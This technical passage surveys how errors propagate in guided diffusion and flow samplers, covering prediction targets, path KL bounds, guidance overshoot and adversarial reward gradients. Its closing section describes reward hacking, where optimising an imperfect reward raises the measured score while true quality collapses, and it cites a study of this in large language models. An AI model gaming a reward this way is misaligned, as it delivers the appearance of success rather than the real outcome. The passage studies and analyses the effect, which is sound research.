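| The network predicts | Estimate of the clean sample | Error multiplied by | At $t=0.01$ | At $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise $n$ | $(x_t-(1-t)\,n)/t$ | $(1-t)/t$ | 99 | 0.11 |
| velocity $v$ | $x_t+(1-t)\,v$ | $1-t$ | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| clean sample | the output itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

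Predicting noise is by far the worst choice near the start of sampling, because the state is then almost all noise and the sampler recovers the faint clean part by subtracting two nearly equal quantities.

The derivative has the same problem. For a noise-predicting network with Jacobian $J$, the Jacobian of the clean estimate is $(I-(1-t)J)/t$. If the network is perfect, the two terms in the bracket almost cancel at early times, so the correct Jacobian of the clean estimate is close to zero. But at $t=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in $J$ adds an error of about 1 to it. Lee and Lee bound the size of the guidance gradient. Their bound grows as $1/t$ for noise prediction, but stays finite for the other two prediction targets if the network's own Jacobian does.

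They then add up the errors over a run from a small time $t_0$ to 1. If the network's error has the same size $\delta$ at all times, the totals are proportional to

$$\delta_{\text{noise}}\big[-\ln t_0-(1-t_0)\big],\qquad \delta_{\text{velocity}}\,\frac{(1-t_0)^2}{2},\qquad \delta_{\text{clean}}\,(1-t_0).$$

The total for noise prediction tends to infinity as $t_0$ goes to zero, but slowly. At $t_0=0.01$ and equal network errors, the totals are 3.6 for noise prediction, 0.49 for velocity prediction and 0.99 for clean prediction. Velocity prediction is the best choice by this measure, and clean prediction beats it only if its network error is less than about half as large.

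Lee and Lee argue that the network errors are very unequal. Noise fills every dimension of the image space, while realistic images occupy a region with far fewer dimensions, so noise should be much harder to predict. For ImageNet photographs with 196,608 pixel values and an estimated 26 to 43 underlying dimensions, they expect the noise error to be 68 to 87 times the clean-sample error. This difference affects their ranking much more than the logarithm in the sum does.

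The totals leave out the sensitivity $\Phi_s$, so they measure the errors that enter the sampler but not how those errors compound. An error near the start counts as if it reached the finished sample at its original size, although the remaining flow may shrink it to almost nothing or send the sample to a different group.

Lee and Lee compared the three targets under equal conditions in a small experiment. They placed two crossed lines in spaces of up to 512 dimensions and trained the same network architecture for each target. They then guided the samples towards one line with DPS and 100 Euler steps, and counted how many finished close to the lines.

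| Samples close to the lines (%) | 2 dimensions | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction | 65.8 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Velocity prediction | 96.2 | 91.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |
| Clean-sample prediction | 100 | 100 | 72.4 | 93.3 |

Clean prediction did best in every case, although its dip at 128 dimensions suggests that the effect of dimension is not smooth. The differences also reflect the quality of the base model. In an earlier comparison that Lee and Lee cite, which trained the models identically on image pixels, unguided FID was 8.6 for clean prediction, 96.5 for velocity prediction and 372 for noise prediction.

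They tested large ImageNet generators of similar unguided quality by guiding them towards 143 bird species. One classifier supplied the gradient, and a different one checked the species. The FID in the next table compares the guided images with real photographs of birds, so it falls when guidance produces realistic images of the right kind.

| Model | Prediction and space | FID without species guidance | Lowest FID | FID at the strongest guidance tested | Highest species accuracy |
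|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | noise, compressed | 42.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 29.6% |
| SiT-XL/2 | velocity, compressed | 41.6 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 27.6% |
| PixelFlow | velocity, pixels | 44.1 | 36.2 | 47.7 | 20.5% |
| JiT-B/16 | clean sample, pixels | 46.4 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 26.8% |
| JiT-H/16 | clean sample, pixels | 41.0 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 26.9% |

DiT reached the highest accuracy, but under strong guidance many of its images had similar poses and dark backgrounds. At an accuracy of about 26.6%, the FID was 38.1 for DiT, 34.7 for SiT and 32.9 for JiT-H. Size does not explain the advantage of clean prediction, because JiT-B has 131 million parameters, about a fifth as many as DiT or SiT. The models ranked in the same order with two other guidance methods and on a set of 34 butterfly species.

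The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the prediction target. PixelFlow and JiT have different architectures. DiT and SiT share an architecture and training data, but DiT was sampled with 100 stochastic steps and SiT with 50 steps of Heun's method, a deterministic solver that evaluates the velocity twice per step.

The advantage was also smaller in another task, where the goal was to match a painting's style while keeping the content recognisable. At moderate guidance strength, SiT kept the correct content in 85% of images and JiT-H in 80%, with almost the same distance to the target style (5.49 and 5.48). Under the strongest guidance that Lee and Lee tested on DiT, only 1.5% of images still had the correct content.

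## How errors add up in stochastic sampling

In a deterministic sampler, the remaining flow can multiply an early error exponentially, as Grönwall's inequality allows. When a sampler adds fresh noise at every step, we can instead calculate how much a wrong value gradient changes the probabilities of the possible next states, and add up these changes over all the steps.

### From one step to the whole path

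Suppose two samplers are at the same state $x$, one with the exact value gradient and one with the error $e$. In a short step of length $\Delta$, each moves to a Gaussian-distributed point with covariance $\Delta\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top$, but the means differ by $\Delta\,\lambda\,\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top e$. If two Gaussians have the same covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $m$, the KL divergence between them is $\frac12 m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m$. Here this equals

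$$\tfrac12\,\lambda^2\,\|\sigma_t^\top e\|^2\,\Delta .$$

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm in the KL divergence turns this product into a sum. Write $\hat P$ for the distribution of whole trajectories of the sampler with the error and $P^*$ for that of the exact one. If both start from the same noise, the path KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P^*) = \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\int_0^1\|\sigma_t^\top e\|^2\,dt .$$

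This is Girsanov's theorem applied to the error. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) proves the identity for general controlled processes with the same invertible noise. It also assumes Novikov's condition, which limits how large the error can become on rare paths. *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (2023) and *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) avoid that assumption with an approximation argument.

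The formula contains no Lipschitz constant or exponential factor. An early error still changes which states the sampler reaches later, but the expectation already averages over those states, and at each one the formula compares only the next step.

A finished sample is the last point of a path, so the KL divergence between the distributions of finished samples is at most the path KL. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, then bounds the total variation by $\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}\int\|\sigma_t^\top e\|^2dt\big)^{1/2}$. The table shows the results when $\|\sigma_t^\top e\|=0.1$ throughout. The last column gives the actual total variation in a simple case with one coordinate, a fixed starting point, $\sigma_t=1$ and no other drift.

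| $\lambda$ | Path KL | Bound on total variation | Actual total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |

At $\lambda=20$ the bound is uninformative, because total variation never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, is tighter for large errors but still gives an upper bound of 0.93.

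Small errors in many coordinates also add up. The original Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel image with 16,384 numbers. If every entry of $\sigma_t^\top e$ is 0.01 and $\lambda=1$, the path KL is 0.82 and the bound on total variation is 0.64.

### The objective lost to a wrong gradient

The objective $J$ in Mou's bound is the expected reward minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the base trajectories. Exact guidance maximises $J$, and the same type of divergence between trajectories gives the exact loss in $J$ from following a wrong gradient.

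Under exact guidance, each path has its base probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}/h_0(X_0)$. Since $\log h_0=\lambda V_0$, this gives

$$\log\frac{\hat P}{P^*} = \log\frac{\hat P}{P_{\text{base}}} - \lambda r(X_1) + \lambda V_0(X_0).$$

Averaging over the trajectories of $\hat P$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P^*) = \mathbb{E}[V_0(X_0)] - J(\hat P).$$

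For exact guidance the left side is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[V_0(X_0)]$ is the best achievable objective. Therefore

$$J_{\text{exact}}-J(\hat P) = \frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P^*) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\int_0^1\|\sigma_t^\top e\|^2\,dt .$$

Blessing, Berner and colleagues (2025) state the same relation between control cost and path KL, up to a constant, in *Trust Region Constrained Measure Transport in Path Space for Stochastic Optimal Control*.

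The two-point example confirms this. With $\lambda=2$ and a memoryless schedule, the highest achievable objective is $V_0\approx0.717$. Without guidance, the objective is the average reward of 0.5, a loss of 0.217. The KL divergence of the base distribution (50% each) from the tilted one (12% and 88%) is 0.434, exactly $\lambda$ times this loss.

The loss is second order in the error, so halving the error everywhere on the sampler's paths cuts the loss to about a quarter. Mou's bound is almost linear in the error, but the error is measured on the base model's trajectories. With $\|\sigma_t^\top e\|=0.1$, the loss is 0.005 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.1 at $\lambda=20$.

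When $\lambda$ is large, a small loss in $J$ can correspond to a large change in the distribution. At $\lambda=20$, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a path KL of 2. $J$ can also fall while the measured reward rises, because an estimate whose norm is too large can push the average reward above that of exact guidance but increase the KL penalty by more than the reward gain.

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the path KL between the guided and base samplers as a budget for raising the reward. This KL has the same form as the path KL from the error. If the error is always 10% as long as the estimated gradient, both measured after multiplying by $\sigma_t^\top$, the path KL from the error is 1% of the path KL between the guided and base samplers.

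The identity also shows how a controller can tolerate wrong slopes. Farshidian, Hoeller and Hutter (2019), in *Deep Value Model Predictive Control*, plan a robot's movements over a horizon $H$ and use a learned value function only for what follows. If the value error never exceeds $\ell$, they bound the path KL by $2\lambda\ell\,\gamma^H/(1-\gamma^H)$, where $\gamma$ discounts future costs. The bound does not include the slope of the value function, because the planner compares whole plans. It is infinite at $\gamma=1$, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to diffusion sampling, which has no discounting.

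### Errors on trajectories that training never saw

The expectation in the path KL is over trajectories from the sampler guided by the learned value function, but training usually measures the error on trajectories from the base model, where good samples may be rare.

Suchkov (2026), in *WEIRDO*, handles part of this problem by reversing the KL divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|\hat P)$ has the same formula, but the expectation runs over the exact guided trajectories, and it bounds the same total variation. At time $t$, the exact guided sampler visits a state $h_t(x)/Z$ times as often as the base model, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the base samples. The squared error on guided trajectories is therefore at most

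$$\frac{\max e^{\lambda r}}{Z}\;\le\; e^{\lambda\,(\text{reward range})}$$

times the squared error on base trajectories. The right side is the worst-case ratio in the bounds of Chang and colleagues, about 22,000 when the exponent is 10.

The middle expression can be far smaller. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and $\lambda=10$. If half of the base samples have reward 1, the factor is 2. If one in a thousand does, it is about 960. The factor approaches 22,000 only when almost no base samples have reward 1. Even then it is a worst case, reached only if the errors lie almost entirely on paths to those samples.

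No such limit applies to the trajectories of the actual sampler. A wrong gradient can push the sampler to states that neither the base model nor the exact sampler visits, and this happens in practice when guidance is strong. One remedy is to make a new estimate of the gradient at each state the sampler reaches. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) does this by averaging random draws, and its proof bounds the error directly under the guided distribution.

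Suchkov follows the error from the training data to the generated distribution. The method fits $h_t$ to the final weights and penalises violations of the equation for $h_t$ that Mou also uses. The true $h_t$ satisfies this equation, so the penalty adds no bias, unlike the slope penalty in Doob's matching. In a one-dimensional test with a million examples, the guidance error was 5.9 times as large with plain regression as with Suchkov's method, and 8.5 times as large with the slope penalty.

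The resulting guarantee is still very weak for strong guidance. If the weights lie between $B$ and 1, the bound on the squared total variation grows as $B^{-5}$. One factor of $B^{-1}$ comes from the change of trajectories, and the other four come from dividing by small values of $h_t$. For $B=e^{-10}$, $B^{-5}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$.

The guarantee also covers only a window of times and assumes that both samplers enter it with the exact tilted distribution. When Suchkov guided a generator of CIFAR-10 images towards animals only within this window, the reward gain was only 11.7% of the gain under exact tilting, probably in part because there was no guidance outside the window.

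### Early errors under the memoryless schedule

Under the schedule $\sigma_t^2=2(1-t)/t$, the path KL gives the largest weight to errors near pure noise. If $e$ has constant length $\varepsilon$ from time $t_0$ onwards and is zero before, then

$$\text{path KL} = \lambda^2\varepsilon^2\int_{t_0}^1\frac{1-t}{t}\,dt = \lambda^2\varepsilon^2\big[-\ln t_0-(1-t_0)\big].$$

This diverges logarithmically as $t_0$ goes to zero. With $t_0=0.01$, 61% of the total comes from times before 0.1 and only 5% from the second half of the run.

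Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the noise finite by adding the step length, $1/40$, to both $t$ and $1-t$ in the schedule. If the gradient error is constant, the first of their 40 steps still contributes 29% of the path KL. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) scales down the noise and keeps the schedule memoryless.

If the gradient error is constant, the path KL diverges under every memoryless schedule, because it is proportional to the integral of $\sigma_t^2$ near $t=0$. For the straight-line mixture, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' criterion for a memoryless schedule is equivalent to requiring that this integral be infinite.

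Whether the error is constant near pure noise ($t=0$) depends on the method. The DPS error shrinks in proportion to $t$, fast enough to keep the early contribution finite. For Gaussian data and a linear reward, the path gradient is wrong by the whole reward gradient at $t=0$, so its path KL relative to the tilted distribution is infinite. A value network can have a similar problem because ordinary regression doesn't force the gradient of its error to vanish at $t=0$. Multiplying the network's gradient by $t$ would make the error vanish there.

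Later noise can erase much of an early error. In an example with standard Gaussian data and a constant reward, the correct guidance is zero, and we add a constant gradient error in one coordinate. By the end of sampling, the stochastic sampler multiplies a displacement made at time $s$ by $s/(s^2+(1-s)^2)$ on average. At $s=0.1$ this factor is 0.12, whereas the deterministic sampler multiplies the same displacement by 1.10. The table shows the total effect for $\lambda\varepsilon=1$.

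| Error starts at | Path KL | Actual KL of finished samples (stochastic) | Shift of the mean, stochastic | Shift of the mean, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_0=0.1$ | 1.40 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.75 |
| $t_0=0.01$ | 3.62 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 4.05 |
| $t_0=0.001$ | 5.91 | 1.23 | 1.57 | 6.35 |

As $t_0$ falls, the path KL keeps growing, but the error in the stochastic sampler's final samples levels off. The deterministic sampler doesn't erase earlier errors, so the shift in its samples grows without limit, even though an error $e$ enters its velocity at only half the size it has in the stochastic sampler's drift.

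*A Unified Kullback–Leibler Divergence Analysis of Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a general form of this contrast. Noise makes an existing KL divergence shrink exponentially, at a rate proportional to the noise level, while an exact deterministic flow leaves it unchanged. Trajectories may still approach each other in such a flow, but both distributions then also narrow, which keeps the divergence the same.

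In *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) avoid the heavy early noise. They train a deterministic correction to the velocity and compute its gradients only for the last steps, which cuts the time for an update of the image generator FLUX.2-Klein from 345 to 32 seconds. The drawback is that the method no longer targets the tilted distribution exactly.

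### Errors that do not change the distribution

The path KL also counts errors that move individual samples without changing their distribution. For example, rotating a round Gaussian about its centre changes every path but not the density.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, split the score error into a gradient part and a part that only circulates probability. They prove that the same bound on the KL divergence of the finished samples holds with only the gradient part of the error. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the gradient part by about two orders of magnitude, while the circulating part rose early, then stayed level, and by the end made up nearly all of the estimated error. For their smallest networks on Fashion-MNIST, the gradient part had a rank correlation of 0.97 with FID, compared with 0.76 for the full error.

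A value-gradient error changes the guided sampler's score by $\lambda e$, so the same split applies to guidance. The split gives no improvement when a network outputs the value, because the error is then itself a gradient. A network that outputs the gradient directly may have a circulating error, which lowers $J$ but does not affect the distribution of finished samples. Yu and colleagues' concern that such an output may not be the gradient of any function is therefore less serious for this distribution than it seems.

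The improved bound still adds up the errors from all times at full weight. Khelifa and colleagues expect later noise to dissipate some of these errors and amplify others, but they do not determine which ones reach the finished sample.

### When the sampler adds no noise

Two deterministic samplers with different velocities follow different curves from the same starting point. Their path distributions do not overlap, so the path KL is infinite however small the velocity error is.

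Reducing the noise gradually shows how the bound fails. Keep $\sigma_t$, a number times the identity matrix, as the guidance schedule, but let the sampler add noise with variance $a\sigma_t^2$. Keeping the same target distribution at every time requires multiplying the gradient by $\frac{\lambda}{2}(1+a)\sigma_t^2$, and Girsanov's theorem gives

$$\text{path KL} = \lambda^2\,\frac{(1+a)^2}{8a}\;\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|\sigma_t^\top e\|^2\,dt .$$

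For the same error and expectation, this is smallest at $a=1$, the sampler considered so far. It is 1.6 times as large at $a=0.25$, 25 times as large at $a=0.01$ and infinite at $a=0$.

*Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) shows that in a deterministic flow, an accurate velocity does not guarantee a small KL divergence, even when comparing only the distributions of finished samples rather than whole paths. Let $\delta$ be the drift error and $g$ the difference between the scores of the two distributions. The KL divergence changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}[\delta\cdot g]$, and $g$ can be very large even when $\delta$ is small. Noise adds the term $-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$, so the total rate is at most $\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, the same rate as in Girsanov's bound.

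For example, suppose samples are spread evenly along a line and the drift has an error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ for one unit of time. Without noise, the samples gather in narrow clusters. No sample moves more than about 0.003, but the KL divergence reaches 8.6. With noise of $\sigma_t=1$ and the same drift error, the KL divergence is at most 0.00005, because the noise smears out the clusters as they form.

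Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2023), in *The probability flow ODE is provably fast*, combine the two approaches by alternating short deterministic stretches with correction steps that add noise. Each stretch lasts about $1/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the score, so errors grow by at most a constant factor within each stretch. The noise then turns a small displacement into a small total-variation error. For a total-variation error of $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the better version needs about $L^2\sqrt d/\epsilon$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem covers unguided sampling and requires a score network with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$.

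### What KL and Wasserstein bounds tell a user

A bound on total variation limits how much the probability of a yes-or-no outcome can change. If exact guidance would let a robot succeed in 84% of attempts and the total variation is at most 0.05, the actual success rate is at least 79%. A small Wasserstein distance gives no such guarantee, because a tiny displacement can make a gripper miss an object.

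A Wasserstein bound is useful when a sample's score changes gradually as the sample moves. If moving a sample by one unit changes its score by at most $K$, the average scores of two distributions differ by at most $K$ times the Wasserstein distance between them. Such bounds also exist for samplers without noise. *Robustness and Structure Preservation in Flow-Based Generative Models via Wasserstein Path-Space Divergences* (2024) proves one in $W_1$, the version of the distance that averages movements without squaring them.

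The same error can look small by one measure and large by the other. In the example with 16,384 coordinates, suppose that $\sigma_t=1$, there is no other drift and all paths start from one fixed point. Each coordinate then shifts by 0.01 against a standard deviation of 1, which would hardly be visible in an image. But the actual total variation is 0.48, because a statistical test can combine evidence from all the coordinates.

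The reverse can happen when the flow drives trajectories apart. In Kunkel's example with velocities $5x$ and $5x+0.01$, the means still end up 0.295 apart when noise with $\sigma_t=1$ is added and the drift is left unchanged. The total variation distance is at most 0.005, since the shift is small compared with the samples' standard deviation, which is now about 156.

The path KL also limits how efficiently a user can correct the samples by reweighting them. Blessing and colleagues note that the variance of the weights is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, where KL is the divergence of the exact sampler's path distribution from the actual sampler's. At a path KL of 5, the variance is at least 147, so even a large batch would contain few samples with substantial weight.

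## How guidance takes samples to where the models are wrong

Training averages a model's error over the states that occur in training, so large errors in rarely visited regions barely raise the average. If those states follow a standard Gaussian, about one in 3.5 million lies above 5, and an error of 100 in that region adds only 0.003 to the mean squared error. An unguided sampler almost never goes there, but guidance can push it there. The models are less accurate there, so the next step starts from a worse state.

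This feedback can make errors grow when they would otherwise shrink. Suppose trajectories of the exact guided flow converge at an exponential rate of 5, and the learned velocity is wrong by 0.01 on the correct path. If the error is the same everywhere, the sample ends 0.002 from its correct position after one unit of time. If the error instead points away from the path and rises by 10 per unit of distance from it, the net effect is that trajectories separate at an exponential rate of 5, and the sample ends 0.295 away.

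### Overshooting the data

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in deterministic sampling, strong classifier-free guidance can move samples away from the data even when every score is exact. In the paper's main example, two classes occupy separate intervals, such as 1 to 2 and −2 to −1. The class of a finished sample is therefore certain, so the tilted distribution is the same at every guidance weight $w$. Yet as $w$ grows, the samples gather at the edge of the requested class that is furthest from the other class. Two overlapping Gaussian classes have no such edge, and the samples move outwards at least in proportion to $\sqrt w$.

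On the way, a path can go far beyond the data and come back. For the data points $-1$ and $+1$, with $+1$ as the requested class, the guided velocity is

$$\dot x_t = \frac{1 - x_t + w\,\big(1-\hat x_1(x_t)\big)}{1-t},$$

where $\hat x_1$ is the posterior mean of the model without a class label. The guidance term disappears once the state clearly belongs to $+1$. Early in sampling, however, noise hides the class, so the push continues well past $+1$. From $x=0$ with $w=6.5$, the path peaks at 1.65 around $t=0.36$, two standard deviations above the average state of the class at that time. With $w=50$ it peaks at about 5.2 around $t=0.2$, more than six standard deviations out, where fewer than one in a billion of the class's training states lie. Both paths then return and end exactly at $+1$.

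The return depends on models trained on almost no data from this region. Chidambaram and colleagues construct score estimates that are exact up to a boundary $R$ and equal to $-x$, the score of pure noise, beyond it. Beyond $R$, all the terms in the guided combination cancel, so a sample that reaches $R$ stops there. They prove that for any average score error above zero, a large enough $w$ sends samples outside the data with probability at least $1-e^{-w/8}$, and taking smaller steps does not prevent this.

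The boundary in this proof is $R=\ln(w)/32$, which lies beyond the data only if $w$ exceeds $10^{27}$, far above any practical strength. But the same thing can happen at much lower strengths. In the two-point example, suppose the learned velocities with and without the class label are exact below 5 and zero above it. Their mean squared errors are then below 0.00001 at every time. With $w=50$, at least half of the samples still stop at 5 and never return.

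At the common setting $w=6.5$, the overshoot of two standard deviations is not unusual in one dimension, since 2.3% of the class's states lie at least that far out. But in an image, guidance can push in many directions at once. If it overshoots by this much in ten independent directions, only a fraction of about $4\times10^{-17}$ of training states lie that far out in all ten.

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest projecting the path onto the line between the average images of the two classes and choosing the largest $w$ at which the path never turns back. For a two-dimensional dataset and for handwritten digits, this gave $w=3$, which also produced the best-looking samples. The method failed on ImageNet photographs, where the path did not turn back even at a classifier scale of 25, probably because no straight line separates these classes. For these photographs, they looked instead for pixel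 values outside the valid range, which appeared only at scales above 5.

### Errors that only guidance makes harmful

In two or more dimensions, part of a score error can circulate samples without changing their density, so this part is harmless without guidance. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) shows that guidance can make it harmful. For example, if a round cloud of samples is centred at the origin, an error that rotates every sample about the origin at a rate of 0.1 leaves the cloud's shape and position unchanged. But if guidance has moved the cloud's centre 3 units to the right, the same error moves the whole cloud perpendicular to that shift at a speed of 0.3.

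To describe this in general, let $p^c$ and $p^u$ be the densities of noisy states with and without the class label. Each score estimate has an error with two parts:

$$\hat s^{c}-s^{c} = g^{c}+k^{c},\qquad \nabla\cdot(p^{c}k^{c})=0,$$

and likewise for $u$. Here $g^c$ is the gradient of some function, and $k^c$ circulates without changing $p^c$. The guided sampler has a different density $\rho$. Under that density, the circulating errors change the probability at each point at a relative rate proportional to

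$$q = -(1+w)\,k^c\cdot\nabla\log\frac{\rho}{p^c} \;+\; w\,k^u\cdot\nabla\log\frac{\rho}{p^u}.$$

Luo and colleagues call this effect guidance-induced error activation. Without guidance, $\rho=p^c$ and $q=0$. With guidance, a circulating error stays harmless only if it moves samples along the contours of the density ratio or if the two terms cancel. Activation therefore need not rise steadily with $w$. The same formula holds for stochastic samplers, with $\rho$ as the sampler's density.

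For some mixtures of Gaussian classes, they prove that activation accounts for almost all of the damage when $w$ is large enough. In their example, the other classes all lie on one side of the requested class, so guidance pushes samples away from them. The circulating error turns part of this push sideways, which shifts the mean of the finished samples by a distance $\delta$ that grows without limit as $w$ increases. The KL divergence from the exact-score guided samples is at least $\delta^2/2$, while the gradient errors contribute at most an amount proportional to $\delta$, so the share due to circulating errors tends to 100%.

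Luo and colleagues also simulated five Gaussian classes in 20 dimensions, adding artificial errors to the exact scores. The circulating part made up 32% to 47% of the squared error.

| Guidance weight $w$ | KL from gradient errors | KL from circulating errors | Share from circulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.09 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 4 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 12% |
| 9 | 2.74 | 7.83 | 74% |
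| 11 | 2.48 | 19.36 | 89% |

A mixture of Gamma distributions gave similar results, with a share of 87% at $w=11$. These errors are artificial, so the figures don't measure how large the effect is in a trained image generator.

Luo and colleagues tested a remedy on trained models by fitting a scalar function whose gradient matches the network's score and using that gradient instead. An ideal fit removes the circulating part and keeps the rest. On CIFAR-10, filtering made almost no visible difference without guidance ($w=0$), which fits the explanation. At $w=6.5$ and $w=9$, the original model's images were badly distorted and washed out, while most of the filtered model's images kept clearer outlines of aeroplanes, cars and animals. But the comparison is only visual, the fitted function may also change the gradient part of the error, and the filtered images were still oversaturated at the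 highest strength. If the explanation is right, the remedy may do little harm, since Khelifa and colleagues cite work by Salimans and Ho in which forcing the score to be a gradient hardly affected sample quality.

Luo and colleagues study only score errors, so extending their result to value networks is an inference. If a network outputs a value, the error in its gradient is itself a gradient, $\nabla\varphi$, and no part of it can circulate harmlessly under any density $\rho$. If $\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla\varphi)=0$, multiplying by $\varphi$ and integrating by parts gives $\mathbb{E}_\rho\|\nabla\varphi\|^2=0$, so the error is zero. If a network outputs the gradient directly, its circulating error may be harmless only under the base density, and guidance can then make it harmful.

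### Adversarial gradients from the reward network

Reward networks have the same weakness away from their training data. Tiny changes to an image can raise a classifier's score without making the image look more like the requested class. A gradient that points towards such changes is called an adversarial gradient. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods such as DPS are especially vulnerable to these gradients because they apply a network trained on clean images to a predicted clean image.

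They argue that noise smooths a function. If a loss stays between $-C$ and $C$, its average over added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a slope of at most $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, however rough the original is. For example, averaging the ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ over noise with $\sigma=0.005$ reduces its steepest slope from 10 to 0.00004. A classifier trained on noisy images learns a similar average, taken over the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Training only on clean images doesn't limit a classifier's slope in this way.

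The protection weakens towards the end of sampling. The noise level relative to the clean image is $(1-t)/t$, so the limit on the slope rises from $0.8\,C$ at $t=0.5$ to $79\,C$ at $t=0.99$.

Shen and colleagues compared a classifier trained on noisy images with a standard ResNet-50 by following each one's gradient for 1,000 steps from random backgrounds, without a diffusion model. The classifier trained on noisy images produced patterns that resembled the requested birds, but ResNet-50 did not. When they used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards an indigo bird, even a failed image reached a low loss, so the loss alone is not enough to judge whether guidance has worked.

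They propose two remedies. One averages the gradient over about ten copies of the predicted image, each shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered. Adding Gaussian noise to the copies instead would follow the theory more closely, but images have so many dimensions that the average would need far too many copies. The other remedy, the Polyak step size, multiplies the gradient $g$ by a number proportional to $1/\|g\|^2$. A gradient ten times as large therefore moves the sample a tenth as far, which should also limit the effect of sharp ripples.

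The next table compares FreeDoM, an existing guidance method, with and without both remedies on generated faces. Lower is better throughout.

| Target | Distance to target, FreeDoM | With remedies | FID, FreeDoM | With remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1,657 | 1,576 | 38.7 | 33.3 |
| Sketch | 34.2 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 41.3 |
| Text | 11.2 | 10.7 | 46.1 | 41.3 |

On ImageNet, the remedies raised the text-matching score from 25.9 to 27.7. A smaller version of CLIP guided the images and a larger one scored them, which reduces the risk of rewarding adversarial images but may not remove it. For human motion, where the reward is a formula instead of a network, Shen and colleagues used only the new step size. For walking, it reduced the error in reaching the target from 1.64 to 0.43 and the penalty for hitting obstacles from 7.55 to 0.31, so the gains don't come only from better gradients.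 They conclude that only training can fully remove adversarial gradients.

Later work has studied the effect of the base model and guidance through the starting noise. Lee and Lee call a guidance gradient adversarial if it points against the true direction of improvement. They take the probability of an adversarial gradient to be proportional to the squared size of the Jacobian of the clean estimate. At $t=0.01$, if all three networks have Jacobians of size about 1, the formula's value is 10,000 times as large for noise prediction, and four times as large for velocity prediction, as it is for clean-sample prediction. These numbers are useful as a measure of how strongly the Jacobian can amplify a bad gradient, but they cannot be literal ratios of probabilities, because making a gradient longer does not change whether it points the right way.

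Optimising the starting noise leaves the base model's velocity unchanged, but it can still take samples to where the reward model is wrong. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that reward models are too sensitive to fine image detail. It tests a method that adjusts the noise along the reward's gradient and penalises untypical noise, and finds that unnatural patterns still appear in the textures over 30 steps of optimisation for PickScore. *MIRA* (2025) shows that such penalties are not enough because two nearby starting points can produce very different images, as they do on either side of the midpoint in the two-point flow.

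### When the tilted distribution is itself the problem

A wrong reward can also cause reward hacking when guidance is exact. Suppose half of the base model's images are good, with reward 1, and half are poor, with reward 0. In addition, one image in 1,000 has an artifact that the reward model scores at 2 although its true quality is $-1$. The tilted distribution then changes as follows:

| Guidance strength $\lambda$ | Average measured reward | Average true quality | Images with the artifact |
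|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.54 | 23% |
| 8 | 1.86 | −0.71 | 86% |

The measured reward rises throughout, but the quality peaks near $\lambda=3$ and then collapses. For language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger optimisation of an imperfect reward must eventually reduce quality. It proposes stopping at the strength that gives the highest quality, but finding that strength requires some information about the true quality, because the measured reward doesn't show where the peak is.

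A common defence against reward hacking is to penalise the KL divergence from the base model, but Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that this mainly delays the problem. They fine-tuned two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SD3.5 Medium, by reinforcement learning. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but images from runs with and without it had similar flaws once the runs reached similar rewards. This evidence is qualitative and concerns fine-tuning, not guidance during sampling.

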